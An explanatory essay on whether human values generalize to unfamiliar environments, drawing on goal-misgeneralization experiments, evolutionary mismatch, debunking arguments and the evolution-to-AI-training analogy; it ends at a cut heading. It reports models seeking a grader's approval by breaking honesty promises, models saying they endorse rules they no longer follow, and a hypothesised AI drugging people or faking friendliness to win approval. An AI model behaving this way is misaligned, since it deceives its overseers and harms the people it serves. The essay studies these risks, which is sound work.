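# Do human values carry over to environments unlike those that formed them?

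## Human values as something learned from an environment

Human values are whatever leads people to rank some situations above others, such as a taste for sweet food, love of one's children, disgust at cruelty, or the conviction that every adult should have one vote. Natural selection, culture and personal experience each formed these values in a limited range of circumstances. Outside that range, the values may still serve people well, or they may rank situations poorly or arbitrarily. Anyone deciding whether a value will hold up under a new technology or way of living needs to know which to expect. So do designers of AI systems, who must choose what a system should follow where human judgement fails.

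Three terms from machine learning help state the problem. A person's *value function* is whatever in that person ranks situations as better or worse. People do not carry a tidy formula in their heads, and their rankings often conflict, but the term allows for both. The *training environment* of a value is the range of circumstances that formed it, and a situation unlike those circumstances is *out of distribution*.

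### Why past cases do not settle new ones

A learned function turns inputs into outputs by a rule that nobody wrote by hand. Some process adjusted the rule until it fitted a set of examples. Very different rules can fit the same examples. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The rule f(x) = x fits perfectly, and so does g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), since the added product is zero at all three points. But at x = 4 the two rules give 4 and 10, and at x = 10 they give 10 and 514. Only an example at some other input, such as 4, could distinguish them. Without one, the choice between f and g depends on the learner's inductive bias, such as a preference for simple rules. This becomes a problem under *distribution shift*, a change between the inputs a function was learned from and the inputs it is used on.

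Goals can go wrong in the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and an algorithm strengthens those that earn reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The levels varied widely, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

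This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skill in the new environment but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. (*Misgeneralization* more broadly covers any answers that fail a stated standard out of distribution, when the answers in the training environment were good.) "Move right" had served as a *proxy*, a feature that the agent pursued because it usually accompanied something else that mattered. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must accompany the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Even then, the learner may pick up the right goal, depending largely on whether the proxy is easier to learn.

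The agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a more general result, that training for the highest average reward can still teach the wrong goal if the situations that separate it from the right one are rare enough. So the amount of past experience matters less than whether it included cases that distinguish the two goals.

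An agent that has missed those cases may also have no sign that something is wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after mistakes had happened, apparently because that state did not represent the coin.

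Sometimes it is unclear what would count as a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the trainers cared about colour or shape, and nothing in the training distinguished the two.

What much larger systems learn also depends on what their examples leave open. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained language models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships, who either maximized profit or followed a charter of rules. Every model then learned from 8,192 decisions in which profit and the charter favoured the same choice. On new decisions where they favoured different choices, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the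 time, and those trained on the profit documents followed profit 92% of the time. Replacing only 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut these figures to 13% and 46%. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a different proxy, the automated grader's approval, in a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Late in training, the model broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time after researchers had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty.

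### Selection, culture and individual learning

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with humans, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have, even though evolution selected for having more descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human rationality, had already made this comparison in two essays in November 2007, before the experiments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness, meaning success in passing on genes. Fifty thousand years ago, Yudkowsky writes, taste buds steered people toward sugar and fat, the scarcest and most critical foods. In rich countries calories now do harm and bread lacks the micronutrients that leaves and nuts once supplied, but taste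 buds have not changed. A longer version of the remark, in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, explains that selection cannot tailor behaviour to an individual's particular situation because it has no access to the individual in that situation. If taste buds did track fitness, people overfed on calories and short of micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

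A biologist can still describe organisms as maximizing *expected* fitness, with expectations that suit an earlier environment. That is a fair explanation of why a trait exists, but predicting what the trait will do in a new environment requires knowing how it works.

*Thou Art Godshatter*, the second essay, explains why selection produced many separate desires instead of a single desire to reproduce. No ancestral brain could represent genetic fitness or work out that sugar eaten in the autumn would lead to offspring the following summer. Brains could learn from rewards that came soon after a behaviour, so selection favoured brains whose rewards happened to correlate with reproduction. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had, which eventually led to chocolate, contraception and recordings of Bach. People can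 be glad to have a desire even when it has departed completely from what selection favoured. Yudkowsky does not regret the result, and asks what would be so good about a future full of efficient replicators.

Selection is also the slowest of the processes at work. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, estimates the speeds in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection shifts the balance of genes once. If even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes to the next through culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, but the ranking of speeds is hard to dispute.

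Each process has its own training environment. For selection, it is the conditions in which ancestors lived and bred over many generations. For culture, it is the circumstances in which earlier generations tried a norm, kept it and taught it to their children. For an individual, it is one life in one place and time.

Pope uses this idea to argue against comparing humans to misgeneralizing AI. The comparison usually treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope replies that people learn throughout their lives, so modern humans are a new training run in a modern environment. On this view, the differences between modern and ancestral behaviour show only that different training gives different results.

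People learn much of what they value from the environment they grow up in, so that environment is not new to those values. Someone who grew up with telephones, for example, formed opinions about telephone manners in a world that had telephones. This is less true where natural selection fixed the reward signal itself. A child in a city full of cheap sugar learns what to eat there, but learns it partly from the same sweetness that guided foragers. Early learning also doesn't help when the environment changes in the middle of a person's life, because what they learned is then out of date too. How far a new environment departs from the one that formed a value therefore depends on which process formed it. Ice cream is unlike the foods that shaped human taste buds, for instance, even though a modern child grows up with it.

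### Wanting, liking and endorsing

"Value" also covers several states that usually occur together. *Wanting* a thing means being motivated to pursue it, *liking* it means enjoying it, and *endorsing* it means approving of it on reflection. A hungry person eating a decent meal does all three. Someone who keeps checking a phone without enjoying it wants to check it but doesn't like doing so. Yudkowsky describes a milder conflict in his remarks on chocolate. It tastes good and makes the eater want more, but he wishes it did less harm and would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or the human body.

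The distinction matters for evidence, because behaviour mostly reveals wanting. In Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described a difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. If a student procrastinates and misses a deadline, an observer who assumes that people pursue their goals perfectly would have to conclude that the student likes missing deadlines. The problem is also more general, because without further assumptions any set of goals is compatible with any behaviour. Someone who picks an apple over an orange may like apples, or may like oranges and have a bias that always produces the opposite choice.

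People get around this daily by assuming that others think roughly as they do, though Shah notes that they do worse with someone from another culture. Asking people what they endorse also helps, but they may not act on what they say. As a small example, the charter-trained models of Baines and colleagues kept endorsing the charter in conversation at about the same rate after they had mostly stopped following it.

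Wanting, liking and endorsing can also come from different processes. A person may like sweetness because of natural selection, want a particular brand because of childhood experience, and endorse fasting because of a religious tradition. A new environment can disrupt one of these without affecting the others.

### Dai's argument and Shah's reply

In his essays, Yudkowsky measures human desires against genetic fitness, a standard hardly anyone lives by. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, asked in two 2018 posts, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* and *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, whether human values might fail in ways that people themselves would mind. Machine-learned systems tend to go wrong under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, inputs someone has searched out because they make a system fail. Dai saw no reason why human value functions should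 be free of the same faults, since humans are also products of learning and nobody designed them with much foresight.

An AI that sincerely tries to help could trigger those faults. It might put people in new situations, or give them new powers, faster than their moral development could follow. It might offer pleasures that are irresistible to some part of human motivation. While searching for what people most want to hear, it might also find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

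In the discussion that followed, Dai went further and suspected that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, whose borders are hard to draw, and judge badly everywhere around it. This differs from the common view that people behave oddly only in rare cases, as if they had software bugs. In one of Dai's examples, a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures who seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps if they never mean to reopen it, and whether it matters if an identical copy is running elsewhere. People's gut feelings did not develop in situations like this, and leaving the game on is not automatically the safe choice, since it may use up resources that could do more good in another way.

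Shah agreed with much of this. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah imagines people who exist as software and can copy themselves. If every copy had an equal vote, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election, and human experience doesn't show what should happen instead. Replying to Dai, Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be badly wrong outside current environments, but thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when a case is strange. Explicit reasoning has already worked well in environments far from the ancestral one, whereas adversarial examples fool current machine-learning systems on inputs very close to their training data.

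Dai answered that explicit reasoning can be wrong for a long time even if it eventually converges, and that perhaps only a few people reason well enough to reach that point. Intuition and reasoning check each other, and a clash between them produces a useful feeling of confusion. But they can err in the same direction, as when people reason toward what they already want, or one can overrule the other. Shah conceded that some false arguments probably do persuade people.

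The record that Shah points to is real, but most of it concerns facts. An engineer whose bridge falls down learns that something was wrong. Reasoning about what to value gets no such correction unless someone has first said what would count as a mistake. Dai's claim is an intuition, and Dai admitted to having no formal account of it. Human lives are also far more varied than levels of CoinRun, where a little variety helped a great deal. The analogy makes it plausible that human values could fail out of distribution, but it doesn't show how wide a range of environments they are reliable in. There is little reason to expect that range to be the same for a sweet tooth as for a belief in equal votes.

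### How to judge a particular value

Someone judging whether "one person, one vote" will hold among Shah's self-copying voters first needs a standard for telling a value that has failed from one that has merely changed, though whether human values can be wrong at all is disputed. They can then ask whether the thing people want still brings what it used to, such as protection from bad rulers. Getting it may also please people less than they expect, or for less time. Earlier technologies give some idea of how the value might shift on its own. They can also test the moral judgements behind the value on unfamiliar cases to see whether the answers stay consistent. Finally, they need to check the concepts, because "person" may no longer refer to one thing, a breakdown that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering.

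Asking what an AI system should follow is not much use until that is done. The system could act on the voters' present judgement or, as Dai proposed, on the judgement of idealized humans who reflect in safe and familiar surroundings. If the system's actions would change what the voters value, someone has to choose between the earlier values and the later ones. Some doubt will remain after this, and the last step is to decide what to do in the meantime, when a wrong choice may be irreversible.

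## Choosing the standard by which a value has failed

The CoinRun agent failed when it ran past the coin, because its trainers wanted it to collect the coin. Human values have no trainer whose intentions could set the standard for failure. So anyone who says that a value has failed in a new environment has to say what it failed to do, and people mean at least four different things by "failed".

Evolutionary biologists measure a desire against reproductive fitness, so for them a desire fails when it stops helping people leave descendants. In daily life people measure a value against their other values. A taste for gambling fails when it makes someone lose the house and the marriage that they care about more. Many philosophers ask instead whether the person would still endorse the value with better information and time to think. Others believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks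 of them. In their view a value fails when it ranks a worse situation above a better one, even if everyone shares the value and nobody would give it up.

### Contraception by four standards

The desire for sex formed in an environment where sex often led to children. Contraception breaks that link, and the desire carries on as before.

In *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli (2018) treat this as a case of *evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait works differently because the environment changed faster than selection could adapt the trait. They separate a mismatch's effect on fitness from its effect on the people involved, and give an example of each combination. Eating large amounts of processed sugar lowers fitness and is bad for the eater. Birth control also lowers fitness, but it is desirable for people who don't want children. Favouring relatives over better-qualified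 candidates in a business can raise fitness and still be undesirable. Internet dating can raise fitness and please its users, at least those attractive enough to gain from a worldwide choice of partners.

By the standard of fitness, then, the desire for sex fails once contraception is available, but it usually doesn't fail by the other values of people who use contraception and don't want children. Someone who hoped for a large family but kept postponing it until it was too late has lost out by their own values. Contraception may also have smaller drawbacks. Li and colleagues cite studies that link oral contraceptives to greater jealousy toward partners, although a correlation can't show that the pill was the cause.

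Reflection will lead different people to different answers. One person who uses contraception may think it over and approve. Another, brought up in a religion that forbids it, may use it with relief and still conclude that they shouldn't. An observer could not tell from their behaviour alone which of them approves.

If the standard is moral truth, whether a value has failed depends on which moral claims are true. Contraception protects something important if people have a right to decide whether to become parents. But some philosophers argue that it is a loss when happy people never come to exist, and if they are right, the smaller population counts against contraception even if its users are content. Learning more about the users would not settle which view is correct.

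### Falling birth rates as a test of fitness

Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialized regions they fell from three or four to two or fewer, according to *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Li and colleagues note that fertility in all East Asian and many European countries is now well below the level that would keep the population steady. That level is about 2.1 births per woman. At 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, so the great-grandchildren's generation is less than a third the size of the original.

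Selection depends on how many descendants a person has in the long run compared with other people, so births alone don't measure fitness. Parents of two could in principle overtake parents of four by giving each child a better start in life. But to have more grandchildren, they would need each of their two children to raise more than twice as many children as each of the four. Where nearly all families are small, a good education is unlikely to make that much difference.

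Contraception may also be only a way for people to act on some other change. Li and colleagues point out that modern population densities are up to 100,000 times those of ancestral environments. They suggest that people may respond to crowding as a sign of fierce competition for resources, and put off marriage and children. Selection could eventually reverse the decline in births. Once sex no longer reliably produces children, people who actively want children have more of them, and if genes influence that wish, it will slowly become more common.

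Even so, contraception has very probably lowered the fitness of those who use it to have fewer children, and hardly any of them would mind. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares offers the reader a trade in which they die now and something made from their atoms spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can. Someone who judged their life by fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it horrible. The book's supplement gives a less extreme example, a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing every illness without changing their personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, although the children would no longer carry their genes.

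These are guesses about what people would say, but they are hard to doubt. Fitness helps to explain where a desire came from and which circumstances it relies on. But it gives people a reason to correct the desire only if they want, for other reasons, what selection favoured.

### Can a value system be wrong?

If fitness isn't the standard, anyone who says a value has failed must appeal to something closer to the person who holds it. A commenter who replied to Dai's 2018 argument doubted that this was possible. The commenter argued that an image classifier can be wrong because its labels disagree with human judgement or the facts, but a person's value system has nothing comparable outside it. For the purpose of aligning an AI, the value system is the ground truth, so it can't be misaligned with itself. It might fail to match an objective morality, but then, the commenter argued, designers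 should align the AI with that morality instead of human values. Values can also be inconsistent or change over time, but the commenter regarded those as separate problems.

Value functions may give random answers in alien situations, and it seemed wrong to Dai to treat those answers as someone's real values and maximize them. The commenter wasn't sure "random" was a criticism. A value that a person holds for its own sake has no further reason behind it, so in a sense every such value is arbitrary.

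Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values a person learned as a child about familiar situations, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value someone holds because cosmic rays once struck their brain. A ranking that comes from random extrapolation looks more like the cosmic-ray value.

The example is persuasive because of how people would react to learning the value's origin, not because of the origin itself. Neither natural selection nor a cosmic ray is directed at human welfare, yet people don't disown the love of their children when they learn that it evolved. Someone who learned that radiation had given them a passion for counting blades of grass would probably want to be rid of it, since it connects with nothing else in their life. So this reply depends on another standard, either the person's other values or what they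 would endorse on reflection.

Dai's other reply is stronger. The commenter had predicted that they would feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai suggested that people's values apply to the high-level mental models they build of physical reality, not directly to reality itself. When a situation is too alien, people can't build a model of it, so they have nothing to apply their values to. People can also build a bad model of a situation without feeling that anything is strange. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities may work as adversarial examples against the part of the mind that estimates how much a person's actions help others.

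A donor to such a charity has made a mistake by their own standard, since they wanted to help and didn't. The commenter could correctly answer that the mistake is in the donor's beliefs, not their values. But that hardly helps anyone who has to rely on the donor's judgement, because the donor still ranks the wrong charity first.

The case where no model forms is different, because better information may not help. It is also distinct from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two options, a small bonus added to one of them should decide the choice. Suppose a person can't say whether it would be better for humanity to merge into a single mind or to remain separate. Slightly better music in the merged future would not decide it for them. Their values don't rank the two futures at all, so an AI that recorded a tie would misread those values.

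A reader of the same discussion posed a dilemma. If human values fail in some situations and people can never tell, the problem has no solution. If people can tell, their complete values, including the part that lets them notice, never really failed. The second half assumes that people who can notice a mistake will notice it in time. A person may recognize an addiction only after losing ten years to it.

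The objection works against anyone who calls a value wrong without naming a standard. It fails when one of a person's values damages others they hold. The commenter calls this mere inconsistency, but it is still a failure. If the standard is reflection, the strength of the objection depends on the value. People who oppose cruelty generally want to be right about it, so by their own lights they should let reflection correct what they think now. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream isn't trying to be right about it, so "I just like it" answers every criticism except those about health and money. If the standard is objective moral truth, the objection shows only where designers should look if such truth exists. Dai thought philosophical reasoning might establish whether it exists and what it implies for alien situations.

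### Evolutionary debunking arguments

Some philosophers think human origins give people reason to doubt that they could recognize such truths. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that they were once given a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but they no longer have grounds for holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

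An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to values. Its premises are that natural selection strongly influenced what people value and that selection does not track moral truth. Its conclusion is that people aren't justified in holding moral beliefs based on those values. Like the discovery of the pill, the argument removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

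The argument depends mostly on the claim about tracking. Selection favours true beliefs about some things. Ancestors who misjudged the edge of a cliff were more likely to fall, which gives us an evolutionary reason to trust human judgement about cliffs. By contrast, ancestors who believed that they ought to feed their children left more descendants than those who didn't, and would have done so whether or not the belief was true.

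Two versions of the argument, both from 2006, drew the most attention. Joyce held that moral judgement comes from an innate capacity that evolved because it fostered cooperation. If that explains people's values, moral truths play no part in the explanation, and people have no reason to suppose that their values reflect those truths. Sharon Street argued that selection could have pushed values in any direction that helped reproduction, and that nothing suggests knowing moral truths would have helped. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if the values it produced were correct.

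Street took the argument to count against moral facts that are independent of people's attitudes, not to show that nothing matters. She proposed that moral facts are what a suitable procedure would construct from those attitudes. On this view, a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts. This removes the coincidence, but it doesn't protect every moral belief. Dale and Saad imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If fully informed reflection would lead people to drop that rule because of certain facts about evolution, then the rule is false even on Street's view, and evidence for those facts is evidence against it.

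Critics reply that the argument proves too much, because similar reasoning would undermine many beliefs outside morality. The causal claim also needs qualification, because culture and individual learning shape values much faster than selection does, as Pope's figures suggest, and some moral beliefs, such as concern for distant strangers, go against what selection would favour. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use that contrast to argue that the evolutionary argument undermines self-interested values but not universal benevolence. François Jaquet makes a similarly limited case against the belief that humans matter more than other animals, which he traces to tribal loyalty.

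Limited arguments like these are more useful than sweeping ones for judging whether a value will carry over to a new environment. A value can misgeneralize only if it gave good answers where it formed. The belief that slavery was natural, for instance, was as wrong in the societies that taught it as it would be anywhere else. If selection never tracked moral truth, nobody can assume that a value's original answers were good, and the novelty of the environment is not the problem. Sweeping debunking arguments therefore don't help decide which environments a value is safe in, while a limited argument can at least identify a value that deserves suspicion everywhere.

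### What debunking means for an AI's target

The designers of an AI system have to choose an *alignment target*, meaning what the system is supposed to follow. Dale and Saad argue that debunking affects even a psychological target, under which the system does what people want. Designers might choose such a target to avoid the dispute, since wanting something makes no claim about moral truth. But many people want their moral views to take account of the best evidence, which may include evidence about how those views arose. A system that faithfully serves these people has to consider which of their values they would keep in light of that evidence.

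A procedural target, such as the result of a vote or a formula that combines many people's preferences, also depends on who takes part. If people turn out to be biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation open to their ancestors, a rule that ignores digital minds' preferences would rest on a debunked belief. People's sense of which procedures are fair could be debunked in the same way if it spread because it helped groups survive.

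Designers could also aim directly at what is good or right, for example by telling the system to benefit all sentient beings. Debunking arguments might rule out some of these normative targets, but they might also add others, because people who lose confidence in familiar moral views have to take seriously some that they used to dismiss. Designers could try to avoid human error by taking an indirect approach and telling the system to follow whatever moral theory turns out to be true. But choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement, so the most ambitious debunking arguments apply to it too.

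Dale and Saad call these debunking arguments extremely controversial. But the arguments can matter even if they are unsound, because they can reasonably lower someone's confidence in a moral view without refuting it, and an AI system could change its values in response to a bad argument as well as a good one. If a system first encountered them after its release, its values might shift when its developers were no longer testing it. Training a system on a selection of these arguments is also risky. A system that learned to reject bias against other species because that bias comes from tribal loyalty might go on to reject everything else that comes from tribal loyalty, including the special importance of friends and family. Partly for these reasons, Dale and Saad favour a moral parliament, in which several moral views share control.

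Given these arguments, nobody can apply moral truth as a standard with confidence. For most practical purposes, we can instead judge a value by the person's other values, which anyone can check, or by reflection, which takes longer but can also test values that people share. Moral truth is still a reason to be wary when a whole society's values agree with each other and with its interests.

### Evolution as an analogy for AI training

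Contraception is also used in an argument about AI, as evidence that a trained mind will abandon what it was trained to do. Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how they begin with the human sweet tooth, which indirectly gets people to seek energy. People can now satisfy it with sucralose, a sweetener that supplies none. AI training is also indirect. Developers reward a system when people approve of its answers, and a more powerful system might find that it could win approval by drugging people. Or it might have some stranger preference, and satisfy it with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people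 pursued and what was good for them grew large once technology improved.

No human ancestor ever aimed at genetic fitness and then gave it up, so "abandon" is the wrong word for what happened. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade fitness for other things. The second is that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness would bring about a poor future. Birth rates support the first claim but are not evidence about AI. For the second, Soares relies on a general argument that when an agent pursues its goals hard in conditions unlike its training, small differences between its goals and the intended ones tend to grow.

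The researcher Katja Grace questioned whether humans had failed by evolution's measure. She argued that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist and persist, and that genes are only one case. She thought humanity had a decent chance of spreading to other stars, a remarkable result for urges that worked well 200,000 years ago. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) makes a related point using a narrower measure, reproductive success, which human intelligence enormously increased. Cannell adds that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, the historical record should contain ruins of some that died out that way.

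Grace's critics replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, even if they drive the whole group to extinction, and doesn't reward the survival of a species. Surviving and gathering resources also help with nearly any goal, so human expansion is weak evidence that people share selection's "goal". A stronger reply was that nothing in the past settles whether that goal was to copy DNA or any hereditary material, because DNA is all that selection has ever rewarded in animals. If people replace their DNA with something better, they fail by the first description and succeed by the second. The maze agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line posed the same difficulty. This ambiguity weakens the evolutionary analogy as a measured case of failure, because the size of the failure depends on a description of the goal that people choose afterwards.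 Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything in particular, but he isn't reassured, because a powerful AI might regard human wishes as equally unclear and care just as little about them.

Other critics accept that humans diverged from fitness but deny that this is much evidence about AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the divergence resulted from a very unusual arrangement in which selection adjusted only genomes, while the brains those genomes built learned far faster on their own. To reproduce this, an AI developer would have to create one learning process inside another, give the inner process no reward for human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying cars that exploded because their makers used landmines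 as hubcaps.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this sets an impossible standard. Few historical comparisons have exactly the same mechanism as the new case, so the same rule would throw out almost all of them. The objection is a fair reply to Pope's strongest wording, that evolution should not serve even as an illustration, but it doesn't answer the more specific complaint about how coarse selection is.

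Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) press that complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work is dangerous, so they have an interest in the answer. Selection can act only on the genome, which doesn't contain what an organism learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, as learning adjusts the connections in a brain. Training a network is therefore more like raising a child than like evolution, and the results of upbringing are fairly predictable. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

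But that child still lives among people who condemn interest. The CoinRun agent also did what its trainers wanted as long as the coin stayed where it had been during training. To test whether the value carries over, one would have to see what the child does in a society where mortgages are common.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs greatly from selection, and expect the difference to make things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's online supplements, they point out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. They argue that selection couldn't fit a complete guide to lying into so little space, so the simpler way to make people seem honest and friendly was to make them honest and friendly. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation, so it can produce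 a system that seems friendly in all of them without being friendly.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing AI training to dog breeding. Breeders choose the environment and decide which behaviour to reward, as AI developers do, and most modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Human learning lacks that advantage because the brain's rewards are fixed, and some of them encourage bullying and cheating. According to the essay, the analogy does not hold for superintelligence, since very intelligent dogs might fill the world with ideal owners and get rid of the actual humans.

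Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to work on, a point Pope also makes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. A language model does have concepts of honesty and human welfare, so training could in principle attach its motives to them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can understand a motive without having it, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

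Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has reviewed both sides, traces much of the disagreement to what each side imagines the AI doing. Optimists observe that people can have preferences about things nobody knows how to do, as Byrnes is firmly against making a super-plague but couldn't make one. If an AI acquires preferences like that, they can still guide it when it becomes far more capable. Pessimists question whether the preferences would survive in an AI that continually generates ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them. Each round gives the AI new options and new ways of thinking about the old ones, so it produces its own distribution shift. Byrnes leans toward the pessimists, but also describes a way to address the problem that people already use with their children. They don't know what the next generation will value, but they generally trust it with the future because they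 approve of the process by which it will decide.

Experiments on AI systems bear on this more directly than evolution does, and they support a part of the analogy that doesn't depend on genomes. Baines and colleagues trained their ship-trading models by gradient descent, but the training method didn't by itself determine whether the models learned to follow the charter or to seek profit.

Pope's distinction between training runs limits what low birth rates can show about human values. People who grew up with contraception formed their opinions about careers, marriage and family size in an environment that already had it, so their small families are not evidence that those opinions have gone wrong outside the environment that formed them. The pleasure of sex and tenderness toward babies do come from an older environment, but what they lead to now depends on what else people have learned to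 want.

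## Checking whether a desire still tracks what it used to track

The taste for sweet things served foragers well because sweetness was a sign of nourishment. To judge whether a desire like this will still serve people well in a new environment, we have to find out what it used to bring them and whether it still does.

### How to diagnose a mismatch

According to Li and colleagues, an investigator who wants to show that a desire is mismatched first has to state what the mechanism behind the desire is for, what decision rule it follows, which inputs it evolved to process and what behaviour it evolved to produce. The investigator then has to show either that the inputs have changed or that the behaviour no longer has its old consequences.

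The taste for sweet food is the standard example. It evolved to help people get energy from foods found in nature, and its rule is roughly "eat the sweetest-tasting things". Foragers who followed this rule ate fruit, berries, yams and honey, which supplied calories and some vitamins. A shopper who follows the same rule in a supermarket buys soda and candy, which manufacturers can make sweeter than any fruit, and gets too many calories and few other nutrients.

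A different rule, "eat the most nourishing things", would have led people to much the same foods in the ancestral environment, and the two rules still lead to mostly the same choices at a fruit stall in a modern city. The original rule causes trouble only with a particular set of options, not throughout modern life.

Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, put the idea in a general form. Take a trait P, the environment E_m where it now operates, a reference environment E_r, and a measure of performance f. The trait is mismatched if

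f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r),

which means that it does worse where it is than it would in the reference environment. Biologists usually let f stand for reproductive fitness, but the inequality works with any measure. A person deciding what to eat would probably choose health. Li and colleagues ask for less, since they count a change in inputs as a mismatch even if nobody is worse off. For judging a value the inequality is more useful, because a desire that meets new inputs and does as well as before needs no correcting.

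The inputs to a desire can become more intense, as with candy, or disappear, as when a new mother has no relatives nearby. Imitations can also replace them, as pornography replaces a partner. Changes in a desire's consequences are harder to notice because everything looks familiar. Li and colleagues give the example of people's preference for tall, physically strong leaders. The preference made sense when leaders hunted, fought and led the group across country. Candidates to run a company may be no taller than ancestral leaders were, but their height doesn't help them do the job.

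It also matters whether people have a choice. In a *forced* mismatch, the new environment is imposed on them. Children who spend their days indoors with books and screens see fewer of the moving, distant things that eyes may need in order to develop properly, which could be one reason for short sight. In a *hijacked* mismatch, the original is still available, but the mechanism responds more strongly to something new, as when a child with an apple in one hand reaches for candy with the other. A forced mismatch calls for different surroundings, but these may not help with a hijacked one unless they remove the tempting option or make it less tempting.

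Many hijacks depend on a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural cue does. Selection could adjust a response only over the range of cues that existed. If nothing in the environment was sweeter than honey, ancestors who would have liked sweeter foods even more did no worse than those whose liking would have levelled off, so selection didn't favour an upper limit.

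Cues can become misleading even without human technology. Cuckoo chicks beg more loudly than the chicks of the birds that raise them, and the host mother feeds the cuckoo ahead of her own young. The louder call evolved because it benefits cuckoos. A cue that someone gains by exaggerating is less trustworthy than one that changed by accident, because they have a reason to keep exaggerating it.

### Evolutionary traps in animals

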